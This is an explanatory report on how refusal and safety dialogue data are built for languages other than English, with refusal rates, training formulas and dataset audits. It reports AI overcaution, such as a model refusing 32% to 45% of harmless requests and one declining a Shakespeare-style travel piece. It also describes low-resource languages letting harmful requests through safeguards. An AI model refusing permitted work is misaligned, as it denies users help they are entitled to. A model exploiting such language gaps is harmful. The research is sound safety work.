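# Language gaps in synthetic refusal and safety dialogue data

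## How models learn to refuse, and why the language of the examples matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from examples to decline harmful requests. Developers train a model on many short exchanges in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant refuses. These exchanges, called *refusal data*, are one part of *safety dialogue data*, which also includes borderline and harmless requests so that the model learns when to help and when to refuse. Much of this material is *synthetic data*, written by a language model instead of a person, and most of it is in very few languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes existing safety training data as centred on English or Chinese.

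Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released for public download in 2024, refuses most harmful requests in English but few in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave the model the same 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages, using Google Translate to translate them from English. It refused 92.7% of the requests in English and 9.8% in Amharic.

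The size of the gap depends on the model. In the same tests, Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 97.9% to 72.7%. Among newer models, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to about half a percent of harmful requests in both English and translation, while Olmo-3.1-32B went from none in English to 13.7% across translations into dozens of languages.

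### What a refusal example teaches

The simplest refusal example is one request and one reply, and the reply tends to follow a pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 items from a common safety dataset and found that most of the refusals first state the refusal and then give a reason. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) required the refusals they generated to acknowledge the request without judging the person, state clearly that the assistant can't fulfil it, briefly explain why, offer an alternative where one makes sense, and stay respectful throughout.

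Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a request x and a written reply y, training lowers the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which falls as the model gives each successive token of the refusal a higher probability. Neuwinger and colleagues count only the assistant's tokens in this sum, so the model gets practice at writing the refusal and none at writing the harmful request.

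Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair of replies to the same request, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such pairs, RefusEU, in 12 European languages. In one Slovenian item the user asks how to file a false insurance claim. The chosen reply declines and says why; the rejected reply starts to explain how. Write c for the chosen reply, r for the rejected one, and p₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The loss is then

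loss = −log σ( β · [ log p(c|x)/p₀(c|x) − log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that sets how strongly the model responds to the preference. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant answer than it was at the start. SFT on refusals alone never shows the model the answer it is supposed to avoid.

Both formulas are computed over particular words in a particular language. An English example makes an English refusal more likely after an English request, but it does not directly train the model to refuse in Amharic. Amharic refusals improve only if the model handles the two languages partly through the same internal states, which is not guaranteed. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), concludes that safety training in English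 does not transfer reliably, and lists uneven language coverage in the original training text among the causes. A model can also refuse requests in other languages but reply in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused harmful requests in all 12 of their languages, but almost always with the same English sentence.

### Where in training the examples go

A model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Post-training, which includes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, turns the model into an assistant. Developers have mostly taught models to refuse during post-training, but they can do so at any stage.

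Maini and colleagues put refusal examples into pretraining. They scored pages from FineWeb, an English web corpus, for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5, and had a language model rewrite pages that scored 4 or 5 as dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines it. They used these dialogues, along with filtering and several other measures, to train a small model named SafeLM, and the rate of unsafe answers dropped from 38.8% to 8.4%. That drop came from all the measures combined, not from the refusals alone. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the reason to start this early is that later fine-tuning easily erodes refusals that a model learned only at the end of training.

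In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own mid-training data. For each prompt, harmful or ordinary, it wrote a structured document covering the goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, followed by reasoning that led to an answer or a refusal. A second model filtered out the poor examples. With Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers fell from 25.4% to 4.9% before any post-training. Zhao and colleagues share the concern that a model can quickly lose its safety when later training contains little or no safety data.

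That worry applies directly to smaller languages, because developers often add a language to a finished model by training it further on text in that language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened a model's safety even though the new text was entirely harmless.

### Why language models write the data, and what steers them

Cost is an obvious reason to generate safety data with a language model. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that recruiting native speakers to write and label harmful requests is slow and expensive, and human teams that probe models for weaknesses rarely cover languages with little text online. A language model can generate a hundred thousand requests in a language without anyone being hired. However, a well-aligned model tends to refuse to write or even translate harmful requests, which makes safer models harder to use for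 this purpose.

The generator also needs topics, which come from a *harm taxonomy*, a list of categories of harm. Krasnodębska and colleagues took 14 categories, including violent crime, defamation, privacy, hate and elections, from the taxonomy of Llama Guard, Meta's *guard model* (a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe). Their instruction to the generator had blanks for a category, a specific activity within it, a writing style and a language. Filling in the blanks in every combination gave over 100,000 requests per language. Another model, told to decline, wrote the chosen replies, and a copy of it with its refusal mechanism disabled wrote the rejected ones. After filtering, a little over 4,000 pairs per language remained.

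This method spreads examples evenly over the listed categories but cannot target harms that have no category. The filter will not catch the omission either, since Llama Guard, one of the two classifiers that checked the data, uses the same 14 categories. Broad categories help less than they seem to. The published list gives antisemitism as an example of "hate", but whether the generator also writes requests aimed at a minority little known outside one country depends on its training data.

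### What counts as a low-resource language

Companies seldom publish how much text in each language they train a model on, so researchers instead use the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) classes languages as high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource above 0.1%, low-resource above 0.01%, and extremely low-resource below that. In its figures, English made up 45.9% of the archive. Aziz and colleagues merge the bottom two groups and call any language below 0.1% a *low-resource language*. Their examples are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

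Other papers classify some languages differently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) sorts languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data exists for them and puts Hindi in the top group, while Aziz and colleagues put it in the middle group. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists Bengali as having a medium share of the web, but notes that MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test prompts, counts it as low-resource. Swahili has a web share under 0.1%, but the African-language benchmark *TukaBench* (2026) contrasts it with lower-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compare European languages, call Polish low-resource, though its web share is high.

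The choice of test languages affects the results. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.6% of harmful requests in Polish and 38.6% in Swahili. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages it includes.

### Translated, localised and natively written data

Data in another language can come about in three ways. A harmless English question illustrates the difference: "How do I renew my driver's license at the DMV?" The DMV is the office that issues licences in many American states.

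*Translated data* changes only the language of an example. A question about the DMV may be translated into perfectly grammatical Swahili, but it still concerns an American government office that people in Nairobi don't use.

*Localised data* is translated data in which local references replace the original ones. In a Kenyan version, the DMV becomes the National Transport and Safety Authority, which handles licences there. A Kenyan could realistically ask the resulting question, but its outline is still American because someone chose the topic in English before the rewriting began.

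*Natively written data* is written directly in the target language rather than translated from English. For example, a Swahili speaker in Nairobi who is asked to write a question about licences might ask what a *boda boda* (motorcycle taxi) rider needs before taking passengers. A translator working from a list of American questions would not produce that question.

The same steps matter more for harmful requests. Some harms are *global*. For example, a request for help with credit card fraud is recognisable anywhere. Recognising a *local harm* requires knowledge of a particular culture, history or country, as when a request depends on a regional slur or on a massacre that one community remembers and another denies. Translation can carry global harms into another language, but Yong and colleagues observe that machine translation often loses local ones. Translation also can't add a harm that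 the English source never contained. Localisation partly addresses these problems. Neuwinger and colleagues, for instance, keep the frame of an English request and insert real local groups, events and institutions, which varies who is harmed more than what is asked.

In practice, datasets mix the methods. Lemofouet and colleagues discuss LinguaSafe, a test set in 12 languages that contains translated prompts, prompts adapted during translation and natively written prompts.

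### Two error rates, and an answer that fits neither

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Lower is better for both. Here are three imaginary models, each tested in the same language on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Imaginary model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered usefully |
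|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 95 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 10 |

B is the only one of the three worth using, even though it has the highest attack success rate. A has the lowest, at 2%, because it refuses nearly everything, including most requests for recipes. Both of C's error rates look excellent, but it barely knows the language and gives muddled replies to most requests, harmful or not.

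Real models resemble A more often than one might expect. Neuwinger and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b had an attack success rate of at most 0.5% and an over-refusal rate of 32% to 45%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed that the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless only 65% of the time. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, the model with refusals in its pretraining, declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was not appropriate.

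Either rate can also mislead when read alone. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests, so it barely distinguished between the two. In Sinhala it refused slightly fewer harmful requests, 41.4%, but only 11.6% of harmless ones, which is much better behaviour.

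*TukaBench* addresses C's problem by counting incoherent or off-target replies as a third category, separate from refusals and compliance. A refusal rate alone does not show how often attacks succeed. Llama's 9.8% refusal rate in Amharic does not imply an attack success rate of 90.2%, because some of the other replies may have been incoherent or off-target.

### Three ways a refusal can fail

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Amharic, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

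The model may not understand the language, in which case it picks up a few words, guesses, and answers on a loosely related subject. This is common in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters understood the aim of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Misunderstanding can look like caution, because a model that misunderstands a request is less likely to give a harmful answer.

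Alternatively, the model may interpret the words correctly but fail to detect the harm. It could translate the request into good English and still treat it as ordinary. Local harms are the most likely to be missed this way. For example, a slur may also be the everyday word for something innocent, and nothing in training may have connected it with abuse.

The remaining possibility is that the model detects the harm but answers anyway. Its internal state differs between harmful and harmless Amharic requests, much as it would in English, but the difference is too weak or in the wrong range to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues argue that this explains many of the failures they measured.

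These failures often look the same in the model's reply, but they call for different data. A model that can't read Amharic needs more Amharic of every kind, and until it has that, thousands of translated refusals will help little. A model that doesn't recognise certain harms needs examples that contain them, which suggests using native writers. A model that already recognises the harm but doesn't refuse might learn to do so from a modest number of examples in the language, even translated ones.

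## How safety data in other languages is produced

Teams that build safety dialogue data for smaller languages usually start with English requests or a list of harm categories, use machines for most of the work, and have speakers of the language correct or check the results. Native speakers seldom write all of the data. What a model can learn from the data depends on how the teams divide the work between machines and speakers.

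The driver's license question can illustrate each method without any harmful text. If a company forbids its chatbot to discuss driving documents, the model must learn to decline "How do I renew my driver's license at the DMV?" in Swahili as well as in English.

### Generators that decline the work

For ordinary training data, a team can use whichever model writes the best Swahili. For safety data it also has to find one that will cooperate. While building RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues had two models write 500 harmful requests in each language and measured how much of the output was in fact unsafe:

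| Language | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6% | 73.8% |
| Polish | 97.0% | 38.8% |
| Czech | 61.6% | 33.8% |
| Slovenian | 71.0% | 20.6% |

The figures don't show how much of the drop is due to refusals, because a tame or confused question in Slovenian lowers the share just as much as a refusal does. Whatever the cause, both models produced harmful requests most often in English, where they are least needed.

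Some teams choose tools partly because they are less likely to refuse harmful or sensitive content. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) adapted English safety data to other cultures with Mixtral-8x22B, partly because it does not refuse to edit harmful text, and they chose Google Translate partly for the same reason. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) chose xAI's Grok 3 after finding that safeguards in other models sometimes blocked scenarios on sensitive topics in African countries, though they still lost some items to refusals. Choosing a model this way may have a drawback, since the model that will write about a local massacre isn't necessarily the one with the most information about it.

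Another workaround is to split the translation between two systems. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used a guard model to identify the unsafe items, about 5% of the training data, and translated them with Google's translation service. A language model translated the rest. This keeps the unsafe items in the dataset, but harmful and harmless examples come from different translators. A model trained on the mixture could in principle learn to treat one translator's style as a sign of harm.

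### Translating English prompts

Translation is the cheapest method and the easiest to repeat. Adding another language only means running the same script again.

Besides leaving the American office in place, translation can change whether a request is harmful. Joshi and colleagues check for this by translating each item back into English and comparing a guard model's labels for the original and the back-translation. If the license question came back as a question about library cards, they would discard it because the label would change. If it came back as a question about replacing a lost driver's license, the label would stay the same and they could keep the item, although its meaning had shifted. They reason that a wrong label does more damage when training a guard model than a small change of meaning.

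The back-translation check doesn't need a model that can read the target language, so it is practical for languages that models handle badly. However, it doesn't show whether an error arose in the translation from English or in the translation back, so it also discards good translations. It is also a poor test of style, because stilted Swahili may translate back into normal English. A second filter uses a language model to rate qualities including fluency, accuracy and idiom, with a low threshold so that it removes as little as possible.

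### Generating directly in each language

RefusEU generates questions directly in the target language instead of translating them from English. For the imaginary ban, the generator's instruction template would have "driving documents" as the category and "renewing a license" as the activity.

The method still involves translation, but earlier in the process. Krasnodębska and colleagues had built a generator for Polish, and they used DeepL to translate its instructions, category examples and styles into English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The ten styles follow Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for generating varied test prompts, and include youth slang, deliberate misspellings, role play and local dialect. The dataset has 2,889 training items and 1,400 test items in each language.

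Direct generation can add local detail that a translation would lack. One Slovak request in RefusEU, about intellectual property, cites a Slovak statute by number. A generator can also make up such a reference, and RefusEU's manual review was poorly suited to catching this because the reviewer read the sample of 100 items per language in English machine translation. All 1,200 chosen replies were safe and valid refusals, a strong result that can be checked in translation. The reviewer also judged whether each request had the intended style, which is harder to check because machine translation tends to remove slang, dialect and misspellings. The requests matched their intended style in 61 of 100 cases in Polish and 87 of 100 in Italian, but it's hard to know how much of that difference comes from the translation.

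The review also found that only 57 of 100 rejected replies in German were dangerous, compared with 96 of 100 in Polish. DPO trains a model to avoid the rejected replies, so many German pairs train it to prefer a refusal over a reply that would have done little harm. Even with its refusal mechanism disabled, the model that wrote these replies gave unsafe answers to only 49.8% of the RefusEU test requests in German, compared with 88.9% in Polish.

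### Regenerating only the refusals

A dataset can take its harmful requests from one source and its refusals from another. For *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) kept many existing harmful requests and had one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, write all the safe replies. They did this for legal reasons, because many openly licensed datasets contain replies by commercial models whose terms forbid using the output to train a competitor.

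Multi-SFT has 502,818 examples in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German, of which about 1% are safety data:

- 520 requests come from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful prompts. The team divided them into five blocks of 104, one for each language, so that no request appears in two languages.
- 3,644 examples derive from the human-written Aya red-teaming dataset. It has no Italian or German, so Qwen wrote new questions in those languages from English seeds, under instructions to make them culturally appropriate.
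- 1,250 examples, 250 per language, start from requests that team members wrote themselves.

The team manually reviewed all of these examples, but it published quality ratings only for the ten other datasets in the collection, not for the three safety sets.

Spreading the AdvBench requests across languages avoids near-duplicates, but the harms covered then differ from one language to another. If the license question were in the French block, the Italian block would have no counterpart, and the model would have to generalize from the French example.

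Relying on a single writer also gives every language the same manner of refusing, including that writer's assumptions about law and custom. In an English example, a bookshop owner wants to discourage a customer whose wheelchair blocks the aisles. The reply objects, cites the Americans with Disabilities Act, and recommends aisles at least 36 inches wide, which suits an American shop. An Italian reply with the same reasoning would give the shopkeeper the wrong law, so reviewers need to check that replies, as well as requests, are localised.

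### Rewriting by native speakers

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes LoDNA, a dataset for which people localised Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. LoDNA is test data, but a team could build training data the same way.

For the license question, a Swahili speaker would correct the grammar, clarity and meaning of a Google Translate version of the English. This would produce a good literal translation that still mentions the DMV. A native speaker would then rewrite it the way someone in Nairobi would ask, replacing the DMV with Kenya's National Transport and Safety Authority. Keeping both versions lets researchers compare how a model responds to each.

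The rewriters were co-authors of the paper and worked from a shared guideline that they revised as they went. They checked one another's versions and settled disagreements by discussion. This approach probably gives the most natural wording of any method that starts from English, although the same small group wrote and approved the text.

The approach is hard to scale because each additional item takes a speaker's time and exposes them to harmful material. Oppong and colleagues used an annotation tool designed to reduce the strain, and they acknowledge that LoDNA is small. Its topics are also still those of Do-Not-Answer. For Twi, the team partly addressed this by adding English prompts collected from a local community, which they rewrote as questions and adapted to Ghana, but they describe this subset as limited too.

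### Rewriting by a language model

CultureGuard automates the localisation and requires no human input. Joshi and colleagues built it to train a guard model instead of a chatbot, but the requests and replies are of the same kind. They started with an English safety dataset from NVIDIA and asked a language model to separate items tied to a particular culture from those that would make sense anywhere. Its choices matched GPT-4o's 95.3% of the time. Mixtral then adapted the cultural items, changing names, places, food, festivals and idioms while preserving the intent. For India, for example, it might turn a request for a joke about Jews into one about Sikhs. After this step, Google Translate translated the text into the target language. The resulting dataset contains 386,661 items in English and eight other languages.

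Mixtral would identify the DMV as American and replace it with, for example, an Indian regional transport office. It would still write in English, because the team judged that open models write other languages less well. The method can therefore adapt what a request refers to, but it can't capture the slang, levels of politeness or double meanings of a language such as Hindi. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Some were superficial, and sometimes Mixtral returned the text unchanged.

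A less obvious loss comes after adaptation, when four models vote on whether the new text is safe. The team keeps an item only if the majority label matches the English original's. This protects against mistakes, but it also removes items whose label changed for a good reason. A remark that is harmless about one group may be inflammatory about another. If an adaptation captured such a difference, the team would discard it if most of the models labelled it correctly, and keep it with the wrong label if most did not.

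### Starting from local questions or situations

Another way to bring in local knowledge is to collect it before generation begins. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set for guard models that takes its questions from the Amplify Initiative, a Google-led project. For that project, 155 health workers, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 questions designed to draw out bad answers.

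For each question they used, Abdullahi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the country, the subject and any sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, and had it write five to eight rules for a good reply. Two other models then wrote conversations of three to five turns, one version that followed the rules and one that broke at least one of them. If a Kenyan driving instructor had supplied the license question, for example, GPT-5 might have written a rule against explaining renewals, which the assistant would follow in one conversation and break in the other. The researchers used Google Translate to translate everything into the African languages. Four native speakers, who each checked 20 items in one language, helped set the minimum translation score. The researchers dropped Tumbuka because of its scores, and the finished test set has 2,307 items in ten languages.

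African experts wrote questions in seven languages, but UbuntuGuard uses only a subset of the English ones. It was therefore unlikely to include a harm that depends on a Hausa pun, even if a Hausa speaker had thought of it. GPT-5, rather than the experts, determined what a good answer would be.

Azime and colleagues start from situations instead. They drew up ten harm categories from an existing benchmark, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. Given a country and a category, Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English, such as one about a minibus driver in Nairobi whose license is about to expire. For each scenario it then wrote two harmful and two harmless requests, so that the intent changed but the setting did not. Three native speakers from the country judged whether the scenarios were realistic, and three labelled each request as safe or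 unsafe. Google Translate produced the versions in the ten African languages, and speakers of those languages corrected them.

AfriGuard produced about 2,000 requests per language, with human checks at every stage. It labels each request anew, whereas CultureGuard keeps the original label on adapted text. But a model still generated AfriGuard's situations, and speakers of each language could only reject or correct them.

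### Templates

MSafeTemp, which Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026, is an attempt to get local content at scale from a model that would refuse to translate the full request. The idea is to remove the phrases that make a request harmful, translate what remains, and then put new phrases in. The license question would go through these steps, with everything after the second row written in Swahili:

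| Step | Result, in English |
|---|---|
| Original request | How do I renew my driver's license at the DMV? |
| Template | How do I renew my DRIVING_DOCUMENT at the LICENSING_OFFICE? |
| Translated template | The same frame in Swahili, with both slots intact |
| Generic refill | How do I renew my learner's permit at the transport office? |
| Harmless refill | How do I renew my identity card at the registration office? |
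| Local refill | How do I renew my driving license at the National Transport and Safety Authority? |

Each slot has a type that specifies what sort of phrase the generator should put there. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT does the extraction, translation and refilling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checks the results. When a translation fails the check, Gemma repairs only the faulty passages, in at most three rounds.

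Refilling a word can require changing the words around it. In Swahili, "my license" is *leseni yangu* but "my identity card" is *kitambulisho changu*, because the word for "my" has to agree with the noun. Neuwinger and colleagues first had a language model check the grammar afterwards, but an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged were not real and that it sometimes introduced new ones. They now have the generator handle the inflections as it writes.

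The team translated 2,500 English requests from the WildGuardMix dataset into 44 languages for training, reserving 500 of them and all their variants for testing. For a separate test set, it translated 200 requests from HarmBench into 60 languages. In each language, every request has three templates, the translated one and two paraphrases, and each template has up to five generic refills, giving as many as 15 harmful versions. The first collection has about 1.8 million prompts and the second has 216,486. Because all of these are variations on 2,700 requests, they vary much more in wording than in type of harm.

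Harmless versions teach a model to look past the wording of the frame, but they are difficult to make. Only 52% of the candidates from WildGuardMix passed. The team also separated requests that a model can answer fully from borderline ones, where a good answer helps but leaves something out, and used only the first kind to measure over-refusal.

The local refills come from *cultural cards*, each of which lists groups, organisations, places, historical events, public figures and sensitive subjects for one language, with notes on each name's grammar and the role it can play in a request. Gemma wrote the cards, and another Google model, Gemini Flash, checked them. The researchers edited cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. For each template, a judge model decides whether anything on the card fits. It rejects, for instance, substitutions that would turn the victims of an event into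 its perpetrators.

Only about 28% of the WildGuardMix templates accepted a local entry, and localised prompts make up about 5% of that collection. The cards are probably least reliable for languages such as Sinhala and Yoruba, where they are most needed, because a model trained on little text in a language has had less chance to learn what its speakers consider sensitive. The cards are also organised by language, although local details can differ between countries that share one. For example, Kenyans renew a driving licence with the National Transport and Safety Authority, but Tanzanians, who may also ask in Swahili, go to the revenue authority.

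Templates also lose information. The harmful phrases should be one to three words long, and the pipeline drops requests whose harm can't be expressed that way, which makes insinuation and coded language harder to include. Abstraction can also make a harm less specific. In a published Swiss German example, the original request concerns discrimination against women over 35, but the generic refill concerns older people of either sex. Every version keeps the label of its English original, even when a local name makes the request much more serious. Neuwinger and colleagues list this labeling problem among their limitations, along with human ratings of naturalness that cover only some of the languages.

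### Comparing the methods

The largest datasets are the ones that take the least of native speakers' time.

| Method | Used by | Main cost | Scale | Naturalness | Source of the harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Most of these teams, for at least one step | Translation fees | As large as the English source | Varies by language; English references remain | The English source |
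| Direct generation | Krasnodębska and colleagues | Computing | Over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 languages | Composed in the language, but reviewed in English | Llama Guard's 14 categories |
| Regenerated refusals | Baiamonte and colleagues | Computing and manual review | 5,414 safety examples in 5 languages | One model's style throughout | Existing prompt sets and team members |
| Rewriting by native speakers | Oppong and colleagues | Speakers' time for every item | Small; 4 languages | Probably the highest | Do-Not-Answer, plus community prompts for Twi |
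| Rewriting by a model | Joshi and colleagues | Computing | 386,661 items in 9 languages | Adapted in English; sometimes superficial | A fixed list of 12 main categories |
| Experts' questions | Abdullahi and colleagues | Experts' time for the questions | 2,307 test items in 10 languages | Machine-translated | The questions, with rules by GPT-5 |
| Local scenarios | Azime and colleagues | Speakers' time for checking | About 2,000 prompts in each of 10 languages | Translated, then corrected | Ten categories, drawing partly on African sources |
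| Templates | Neuwinger and colleagues | Computing | About 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages | Frame translated, slots filled in the language | The English requests |

A team could also combine these methods by collecting questions from local experts and using templates to generate variations. The experts would then spend their time choosing the harms, while software did the rewording. A person would still need to write each example for harms that don't fit into a short phrase.

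## Audits of which languages and harms the datasets cover

Most published safety data is in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 are in English only and ten in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French each have one dataset in that language only, and the other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its makers translated the test cases automatically from English. Together, the other 143 cover 31 languages.

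The reviewers found datasets by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit and then following references, and they say they probably missed some. Their review also predates RefusEU, CultureGuard and AfriGuard, so the share of English-only datasets may be lower now. But new datasets don't always add new content, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones.

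### Research papers and company reports

Yong and colleagues counted papers instead of datasets. They collected nearly 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops, published from 2020 to 2024, with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and discarded the 28% that were about something else. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers covering any other language rose from 1 to 35.

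Yong and colleagues call this a widening gap, which is true in absolute numbers, but the share of papers covering another language did not shrink. It was 19% (6 of 31) in the first three years and 23% (35 of 153) in 2024.

Those papers rarely studied one language in depth. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Swahili and Telugu appeared mostly in studies of many languages at once, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so the reviewers inferred it from the datasets.

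Yong and colleagues also reviewed the technical reports of 24 models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. The other companies may have done such work without reporting it.

Safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks. The brief gives no figures for this, but the Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and its members are among the few who would know. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks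 cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

### The New Delhi commitments

At a summit hosted by the Indian government in February 2026, leading AI companies announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to improve their testing in other languages. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

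One of the two commitments concerns data on how people use AI. The other calls for companies and governments to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Companies can choose their own tools and methods. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a disclosure scheme that began with the G7 countries.

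Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as the first of its kind but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish their results and allow independent testing. Even then, these steps would only measure the problem. A company could carefully document its model's poor refusals in Hausa without training the model on any Hausa examples.

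### Auditing one language at a time

Overall figures for a dataset or benchmark can hide very weak results or coverage in one language. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an early open model, which averaged 69.3 for harmlessness across the languages tested but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Similarly, a training dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may contain thousands of natively written items in one language and a few hundred machine translations in another.

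In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) separately audited each *language slice*, the part of a multilingual dataset in one language. They chose French as a high-resource language, Swahili as a middle case, and Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, as a low-resource language. Swahili would also count as low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but they put it in the middle because more safety datasets include it.

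Their sample consists of 20 datasets and 25 slices. Seven of the slices are in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One Swahili slice comes from a study that re-tested existing prompts, and they don't count that study as a dataset. They recorded 31 fields for every slice, including how its makers produced the items, how many there are, who labelled them, whether a native speaker reviewed them, and whether anyone can download them. They checked what each dataset's makers said about it against the methods section of its paper, the tables for individual languages and, where possible, the files themselves.

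Someone who read only the abstracts would miss some errors in how these datasets are described. For example, the prompts in *TukaBench* were written in English, translated by machine and then corrected by native speakers, but some descriptions imply that speakers of African languages composed them.

Only one person assessed each slice, although the team discussed difficult cases. Onuoha and colleagues did not measure how often two assessors would agree, and they admit that they criticise other datasets for the same omission. Their ratings of each gap, from none to severe, are therefore less reliable than their counts of what exists.

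### Six harms in three languages

To compare datasets with different labels, the team sorted the labels into six harm categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They counted a category as natively covered in a language only if people had written the items in that language or researchers had collected them from its speakers.

French has native data on hate speech, harassment, self-harm and sexual content, but only translated data on extremism and misinformation. The native self-harm and sexual content data depend on the Aya red-teaming dataset, which has about 900 French prompts.

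Swahili also has native data in four categories, but a different set of four: hate speech, harassment, misinformation and, in part, extremism (examples of incitement to political violence). It has only localised data for self-harm and sexual content.

Hausa has native data in two categories, hate speech and harassment. Its sexual content data is all translated, and its misinformation data is either translated or synthetic. It has no data at all on extremism or self-harm.

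Onuoha and colleagues would fill the gaps in self-harm and sexual content first, because people often discuss these subjects through euphemisms and hints. A Hausa speaker who is thinking of suicide may not use any phrase that resembles a translated English prompt. The finding is about labels, so a Hausa dataset could still contain a few self-harm prompts under a broader heading.

A category can also count as covered when it has very little data. The Swahili entry for misinformation comes from PolitiKweli, a set of political tweets. Only 211 of them are entirely in Swahili, while 6,345 mix Swahili with English. The examples of incitement come from the Kenyan part of the XTREMESPEECH dataset, only about 8% of which is purely Swahili. Mixed-language text is useful because many Kenyans write that way online, but a model may need different examples to handle a request written entirely in Swahili.

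The native data is also narrow in source and script. All but one of the native Hausa and Swahili slices draw on Twitter, and no slice includes Hausa in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some Hausa speakers use.

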